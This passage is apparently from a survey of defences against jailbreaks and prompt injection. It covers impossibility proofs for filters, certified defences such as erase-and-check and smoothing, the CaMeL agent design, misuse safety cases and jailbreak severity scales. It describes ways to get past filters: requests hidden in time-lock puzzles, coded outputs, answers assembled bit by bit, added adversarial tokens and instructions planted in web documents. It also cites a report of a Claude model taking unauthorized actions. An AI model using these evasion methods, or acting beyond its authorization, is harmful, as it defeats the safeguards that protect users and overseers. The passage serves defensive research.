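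The theorem does not cover probes either, because it assumes that the filter sits outside the model, whereas a probe reads the model's activations. A probe can therefore be used to check for signs of the forbidden request after the model has solved the puzzle. This is not guaranteed to work, because a model built to deceive might represent the hidden request in a way that the probe cannot detect. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals.

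The theorem shows that an external filter that uses less compute than the model cannot protect every possible model. The paper's further conclusion, that safety needs at least as much compute as capability, does not follow from this. Safety training and probes may use much less compute than the model and still protect the model a company actually has well.

### When the harm is hidden in the answer

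An output filter could stop the attack described above if the model gave its forbidden answer in plain language. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for output filters, in which the model hides a time-lock puzzle in an innocent-looking answer and someone with enough time can solve it later. Even a filter that runs for longer than the model may be unable to detect the puzzle.

The theorem depends on harm being much harder to recognise than to produce. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem has little bearing on a clearly written recipe for a weapon. It is more relevant to their example of a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of customer. The plan's effects may become clear only when a company carries it out.

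### Judging a text by its meaning

Policies often forbid text because of what it means or does. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can enforce such a policy perfectly. Their first argument concerns programs and relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

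For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first and, if the first finishes, prints the museum's quiz answers. A perfect filter for programs that print the quiz answers would have to work out whether the first program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such filter can exist.

The theorem assumes a policy about program behaviour, and programs of unlimited size running with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs, outputs and computers are finite, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. They think it still indicates a practical difficulty, and point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot prove safe. Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable policy, such a filter blocks infinitely many harmless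 programs.

A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still rarely make one in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed distribution of outputs, and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The guard has a finite list of texts covering nearly everything the model normally produces, and it passes only the permitted texts on that list. The proof gives no general method for compiling the list, but it shows that even though the problem is undecidable, a system can exist that no attacker can jailbreak and that honest users rarely find too strict.

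A company can also control what a program does as it runs, rather than predict it beforehand. No filter that reads only a program's text can determine, for every program, whether it will send an e-mail. But a monitor that sees each action before it happens can stop the e-mail when the program tries to send it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact if the company can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every one of them. This works for a rule such as "never send e-mail without asking", but not for a rule against sending harmful advice, because the monitor would again have to judge the meaning of the text.

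### Coded answers and answers in pieces

Another argument by Glukhov and colleagues also covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can write its answer in any code the user requests, and that a coded text is forbidden whenever the user can decode it into something forbidden. An output filter that receives only "good morning" cannot determine whether the user has a code in which this phrase stands for a forbidden quiz answer. For every permitted text and every forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

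This follows from the assumptions, but it applies only to a filter that sees just the answer and must rule out every possible code. A classifier that reads the whole exchange may see the user asking for the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover methods that examine the prompt and the answer together. They also note that models do not always follow complicated instructions correctly, although better models and access to tools reduce this obstacle.

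The last argument is that a user can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones. In the extreme case, the output filter allows only two replies, "yes" and "no". If the model will answer a question about each bit of a forbidden text, one per conversation, the user can reconstruct the text. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. An output filter that judges each reply separately can prevent this only if it allows only one possible reply.

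The extreme case assumes that no input filter or account monitor interferes and that the model answers every request. A user who splits a request in a more natural way also has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Single letters don't help a user who must already know the text to put them in order. Experiments by Brown and colleagues showed that larger pieces can help a great deal.

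None of the proofs estimates how much it would cost to find an attack on a deployed system.

| Result | What it assumes | Which defence it rules out | What it says about the cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev: unprovable statements | A policy that blocks infinitely many prompts, and a checker that accepts only valid proofs | None, because the proof concerns program length rather than blocking | Nothing |
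| Ball and colleagues: input filters | Time-lock puzzles, varied innocent prompts, a filter much faster than the model, and a model built to open the puzzles | A fast external filter that protects every possible model | Hiding a request is cheap if the target is the constructed model; nothing about other models |
| Ball and colleagues: output filters | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that takes far more computation to recognise than the filter can do | An efficient output filter that detects every harm of this kind | Nothing about finding an attack on an existing model |
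| Glukhov and colleagues: undecidable meaning | Programs of unlimited size, and a policy about their behaviour | A filter that blocks every forbidden program and passes every permitted one | Nothing |
| Glukhov and colleagues: coded answers | A model that can apply any code, a user who may know it, and a filter that sees only the answer | An output filter that allows some answers and guarantees that none hides a forbidden one | Nothing |
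| Glukhov and colleagues: answers in pieces | A model that answers every part, and a user who can combine the answers | An output filter that judges each answer separately | The number of questions in the extreme case, but not the effort of getting the model to cooperate |

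## Which robustness claims can be supported

The impossibility proofs do not rule out guarantees against a limited set of attacks or against certain consequences of an attack. A developer without a guarantee can still measure how much effort an attack takes and estimate the harm it would cause. The table orders the available claims by how firmly they cover untried attacks.

| Claim | What supports it | Against whom | Main cost |
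|---|---|---|---|
| No attack in a stated set gets past a filter that recognises the plain request | A proof (robustness certificate) | Anyone who stays within the set | Many extra checks and more false positives |
| Planted text cannot trigger certain actions | The design of the program around the model | Third parties who plant text | A less flexible assistant |
| Expected harm stays below a limit | Attack tests, expert estimates and a plan for responding | Attackers of stated skill and resources | Continuous testing and quick repairs |
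| Nobody succeeded within a stated budget | A record of one search | Attackers who search no better than the testers | Expert time |
| The system blocks a stated share of known attacks | A static test set | People who copy those attacks | Little |

The claims near the top are the best supported, but they also cover the fewest kinds of attack.

### A proof for prompts with added tokens

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe a procedure called erase-and-check. It needs a filter that classifies a text as harmful or safe, and a number d, the most added tokens it should withstand. In the simplest version, the attacker can add tokens only at the end of a request:

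1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat this until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter called any of these versions harmful.

Suppose the museum's filter recognises "Tell me the quiz answers", but a visitor finds 12 meaningless tokens that make it pass the longer message. With d = 20, the procedure also checks the message without its last 12 tokens. That version is the original request, which the filter recognises, so the procedure blocks the message. It doesn't need to know which tokens the visitor added. For any harmful request P and any addition s of at most d tokens,

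probability that erase-and-check blocks P + s ≥ probability that the filter flags P

No test could try all of the more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions, but 21 checks are enough to cover every one.

The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. For a message of 100 tokens and d = 20, it is:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
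| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues measured the running time with DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained as a filter. Protecting against one block of up to 20 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds with d = 2 to 28 seconds with d = 6.

Used alone, the DistilBERT filter recognised all 120 plain harmful prompts in its test, but an automated attack that added 20 tokens got every harmful prompt past it. Erase-and-check guarantees that no such addition works on those 120 prompts. A faster variant, which checked a random 30 percent of the shortened versions of each prompt, still caught more than 90 percent of the attacks. It has no certificate because it may skip the version that contains only the original harmful prompt.

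### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee depends on how accurately the filter judges plain prompts. With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92 percent. This figure is the share of plain harmful prompts that the filter recognised, so they obtained it without running any attacks. There is no guarantee for the other 8 percent, and an attacker may not need to add anything to them. By the rule of three, the DistilBERT filter's perfect score on 120 prompts is compatible with missing up to 2.5 percent of similar prompts.

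An attacker can also rewrite the request instead of adding to it. A visitor who writes backwards, or asks for a bedtime story about the answers, is making a new request that the filter may never have recognised. The certificate for 20 tokens also does not cover an addition of 21 tokens.

Every extra check is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless texts, independently each time, 21 checks would block 10 percent of harmless prompts. Some harmless requests also contain a harmful one. For example, "Never tell me the quiz answers" becomes a forbidden request if the procedure erases the first word, which it may do when it protects against text added anywhere in the prompt.

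Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. With protection against 20 adversarial tokens at the end of a prompt, DistilBERT allowed 98 percent of harmless prompts and Llama 2 allowed 97 percent. DistilBERT's 2 percent block rate is still 40 times the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for their production classifiers, although the two figures come from different prompts.

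### Certificates based on random changes

Several later defences make random changes to copies of the prompt and go by the majority of the results. SmoothLLM changes random characters in each of N copies. If r is the chance that an altered copy no longer works as a jailbreak, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the chance that the defence holds as

Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) × rᵗ × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

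where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and r = 80 percent, the defence holds 98.8 percent of the time.

To calculate r, the SmoothLLM proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice. In its experiments with two kinds of attack, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and uses data to estimate how attacks behave. This makes the certificate more believable but less general, because a persuasive paraphrase that still makes sense with a few typing errors might not behave like the attacks in the data.

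Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, remove tokens at random instead. Suppose an attacker changes 5 tokens of a 100-token prompt, and each copy keeps only 5 random tokens. About 77 percent of the copies then contain none of the changed tokens, so the attacker can influence at most 23 percent of the votes. If 80 percent of copies of the original prompt led to a refusal, at least 57 percent still will, which is still a majority. But a model can seldom judge a request from five scattered tokens, so Cheng and colleagues train the model to cope with such gaps and leave the fixed, structural part of the prompt intact.

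On Llama 3, the method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 percent and kept 94.1 percent of the model's usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 74.3 percent for methods that alter characters. The drop in attack success was measured on particular attacks, whereas the certificate covers every attack that changes no more than a certain number of tokens.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents another smoothing method, which also works with closed models because it only needs to send them prompts. Its guarantee is informative only if readers know what kind of changes to a prompt the proof allows, and how many. A proof that allows only a few changes excludes most of the ways people rewrite requests. If it allows many, they include changes that turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a certified system then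 has to refuse both.

### Keeping planted text away from the tools

Prompt injection allows a different kind of guarantee, because the attacker is a third party and a program can track which text came from the user. Debenedetti and colleagues used this in CaMeL, their 2025 design for AI agents. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) explains that CaMeL uses the user's trusted request to determine the order of steps and where data may go, and enforces both outside the language model.

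The design relies on a division of labour between two models, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data, but can only return values and cannot call a tool. The caretaker's request for a summary of safety sheets might go through such a system as follows:

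1. The privileged model writes a plan. It will find the sheets, extract the storage warnings and e-mail them to the two colleagues.
2. The quarantined model reads each sheet and returns the warnings.
3. The surrounding program labels the warnings as material from the web.
4. Before sending the e-mail, the program checks the labels against its rules. One rule might be that recipients' addresses must come from the caretaker.

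Suppose one sheet contains an instruction to forward the caretaker's inbox to a stranger. The instruction may completely deceive the quarantined model, but that model has no e-mail tool, and the plan has no step that opens the inbox. The protection therefore doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. This is a major advantage over Spotlighting and the other defences that adaptive attacks broke, which rely on a model or filter to respond correctly to planted text.

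According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the main harms of prompt injection are that an agent sends the user's data to the attacker or takes actions the user never asked for. CaMeL is designed to prevent these harms, but it does not ensure that the text in an answer is true or harmless. If a safety sheet tells AI systems to praise a brand of bleach, the quarantined model can include the praise in its summary. The caretaker asked for a summary to be e-mailed to those colleagues, so sending it breaks no rule. A false storage warning could reach them in the same way.

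CaMeL doesn't stop jailbreaks either, because they come from the user, whose request the system trusts. If a visitor asks the museum's assistant for the quiz answers, there is no untrusted document to isolate and perhaps no tool call to block. Safety training and filters still have to keep the assistant from revealing the answers.

Even the narrower guarantee depends on details. *The LLMbda Calculus* uses examples from CaMeL's own tracking language to illustrate how hard it is to build a fully trustworthy system. It notes that most such systems tolerate a leak of at least one bit (one yes-or-no answer) per run, for instance through whether a program finishes. One bit matters little in a single run, but 1,000 runs could reveal about 125 characters.

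Strict separation also makes an agent less useful. If the caretaker tells the assistant to do whatever a supervisor's e-mail asks, the privileged model cannot plan steps that appear only in the e-mail. Designers often relax the rules for such cases, and *The LLMbda Calculus* advises reviewers to examine these exceptions especially carefully. Other designs, such as Fides, allow more mixing. Fides labels data by who may see it and who may have influenced it. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), it uses the labels to prevent untrusted sources from triggering sensitive actions.

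*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* argues that researchers still need one security criterion that applies to many such defences, assumes the worst possible behaviour by the model, and allows a computer to check the proof. Without one, it is hard to compare two designs that are both said to be secure.

### Linking attacker effort to expected harm

For jailbreaks, companies can usually claim only that attacks take more effort than most attackers will spend. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an invented company whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company has to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold. In this example, a novice has little relevant experience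 and less than $30,000, and must work for more than two weeks to have any chance of success.

The company pays testers to get answers to a representative set of forbidden requests, and records how many answers each tester has obtained after a given time. To keep bans from interrupting the tests, the system tells testers when it would have banned them instead of banning them. The company then adds the time a separate team needed to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

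Experts estimate how many people try to cause the harm each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time. The calculation is then

risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

added risk = risk with the guarded assistant − risk without any assistant

Clymer and colleagues assume that the guardrails only delay an attacker. If a certain set of answers takes 20 days of work with an unguarded assistant, and getting past the guardrails takes another 30 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 50 days as they would otherwise have had after 20. Anyone who gives up after 40 days never gets that far. (In the published formula for the risk without an assistant, the chance of success is that of someone with an unguarded assistant, apparently a misprint.)

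The museum can make the same calculation. Suppose 40 people a year try to cheat on its quiz, and each success costs the museum $1,000 in prizes.

| Situation | Time needed | Successful cheats per year | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 2 | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 1 hour | 30 | $28,000 |
| Guarded assistant | 5 hours | 6 | $4,000 |

If the museum accepts an added cost of up to $5,000 a year, the guarded assistant is good enough at its current $4,000, although six people still cheat successfully. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that reduces the time to one hour, the added cost rises to a rate of $28,000 a year for as long as the jailbreak works. The total for the year is $6,000 if the museum takes a month to fix it, which is too much, but about $4,460 if it takes a week. Whether the assistant is still good enough therefore depends on how quickly the museum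 responds.

Clymer and colleagues therefore include monitoring and repair in the safety case. Their invented company pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets, and updates its models every 24 hours. It keeps testing after release, and it promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is about to exceed the threshold T. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to reach the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough.

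That result depends on the harm taking a long time to carry out. If a few answers were enough to cause serious harm within days, a promise to respond within a month would be useless. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which is doubtful. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain figures. The model is most useful for showing which assumptions could change the decision.

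The example follows AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a step-by-step plan that starts by defining the attacker and the harm and ends with an argument that combines all the evidence. A block rate would be one piece of that evidence.

### Anthropic's argument from response time

In its May 2025 report on Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic makes a similar argument without calculating expected harm. The company thinks nobody can yet estimate the risk of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction from solid real-world statistics, so it aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It assumes that an attacker would need help over weeks or months, and worries most about universal jailbreaks that anyone can find online.

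Anthropic expected such a jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or at most 36 to 73 days a year. An attacker who needs continual advice would repeatedly lose access, but one who could save up questions for a day when a jailbreak works would be hindered much less. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about whether a short period of help could be enough.

The estimate also depends on how quickly Anthropic can repair its classifiers. Creating a new version took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The company tried this kind of repair on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack tests. It asked language models to write variations of the attacks in the first half, then trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11 to 0.53 percent. On one set of advanced biology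 questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

The twentyfold improvement is good evidence that repairs can work against later attacks from the same group of testers. The repairs might not hinder an attacker who uses a very different method. Anthropic expects some attacks to require new defences that take weeks or months to develop, and during that time the company would have to accept the risk or restrict access.

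OpenAI has also adopted the language of safety cases, but for a different danger, that a model might itself act harmfully during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documents for training runs. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its safeguards from training to public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses. Monitoring is the part of the argument that lets a company respond to an attack, but we can't tell from how widely a company monitors how many attacks it detects or how quickly.

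### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

A company that finds a jailbreak has to decide how urgently to respond. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it was developing with partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores on four questions:

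- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much work and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the company has no quick way to fix the problem, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other answers.

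The scale grades a particular jailbreak at a particular time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. Today the same output would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A rating can also rise. A technique that takes specialists months to find scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, but gets the full score once it is public.

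Comparing a jailbreak's outputs with what existing tools can produce is reasonable, because it focuses on the harm the jailbreak adds. But this rule also favours Anthropic's position in the Fable 5 dispute, since outputs that other models can match get a very low rating. The scale has no rule for judging what the same technique might obtain from harder targets. A list of low ratings also doesn't show that a system is robust, since the scale applies only to jailbreaks that someone has found and reported.

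### Rewriting "blocks 99 percent of attacks"

Anthropic's 2025 report supports the claim that in May 2025, the company's new classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of 10,000 attacks made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. The company left out techniques that were too complex for an unguarded model to follow. The 99.7 percent figure could easily be shortened to a slogan that the test doesn't support.

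This sentence is accurate, but it still covers only a static test set, and the 30 or so attacks that got through may all have used one technique. To say something about attackers who adapt, a company has to describe a search. The museum, for example, might publish this claim, with invented figures:

> In November 2026, six experienced testers each spent 60 hours attacking version 3.2 of our quiz assistant, working separately. They knew how its filters worked and used visitor accounts that we did not ban, but they saw only the assistant's replies. We also ran an automated search with 500,000 queries. Success meant getting at least 10 of the 20 quiz answers with one method, and our staff checked the answers against the answer sheet. Neither the testers nor the search succeeded. At the same settings, the assistant blocked 12 of 10,000 ordinary visitor questions. This claim expires on 1 March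 2027, or earlier if we change the model or a filter or learn of a method that works.

A reader can tell from this claim which attackers it covers. It doesn't rule out a method that reveals nine answers, or one that a better search would find. It also provides little evidence about attackers who can see the filters' scores. The exemption from bans makes the test stricter than normal use, so the result may underestimate how well the whole system would do.

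Six testers failing in 60 hours each is weaker evidence than the total of 360 hours might suggest. Suppose the testers were a random sample of people with their skills. If 39 percent of such people could succeed within 60 hours, all six would still fail about 5 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent could succeed, the museum would need 59 testers to work separately and all fail. Few companies can afford this for every new version, so they should report the number of testers as well as the total hours.

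The expiry date matters because attacks improve while a system stays the same. Anthropic promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year, and to investigate and act within 30 days of learning of a change that could seriously weaken its argument. A year can be too long. Only a year after the public challenge to Anthropic's classifiers, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that cost $330 to run. Specific events, such as a new model or a published jailbreak, therefore matter at least as much as the date.

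### Safeguards and release decisions

Judgements about safeguards now affect when companies release their models, and to whom. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules therefore required stronger safeguards for Astra's release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some models to selected partners first, or slowed their release.

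The US government restricted Fable 5 after a dispute over a single reported jailbreak. According to the Center for AI Safety, a week before the model's release President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

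The release pause depends on the classifiers reaching a standard. Amodei announced a separate six-week delay in the same essay, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as a delay in training. The six weeks are therefore not a deadline for better classifiers, although Johnson's article treats the pause and the delay as one.

Amodei's explanation suggests that the standard rises with a model's capability. This fits a safety case, because a jailbreak of a more capable model can do more harm, so the same classifier may no longer keep the expected harm below the limit. But the explanation includes no attack budget, success criterion or false-positive rate that would let outsiders judge when the classifiers are good enough. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models,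 and these evaluators may therefore be able to check evidence that the company doesn't want to publish. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making risk assessments, outside testing and such embedded evaluators part of US law.
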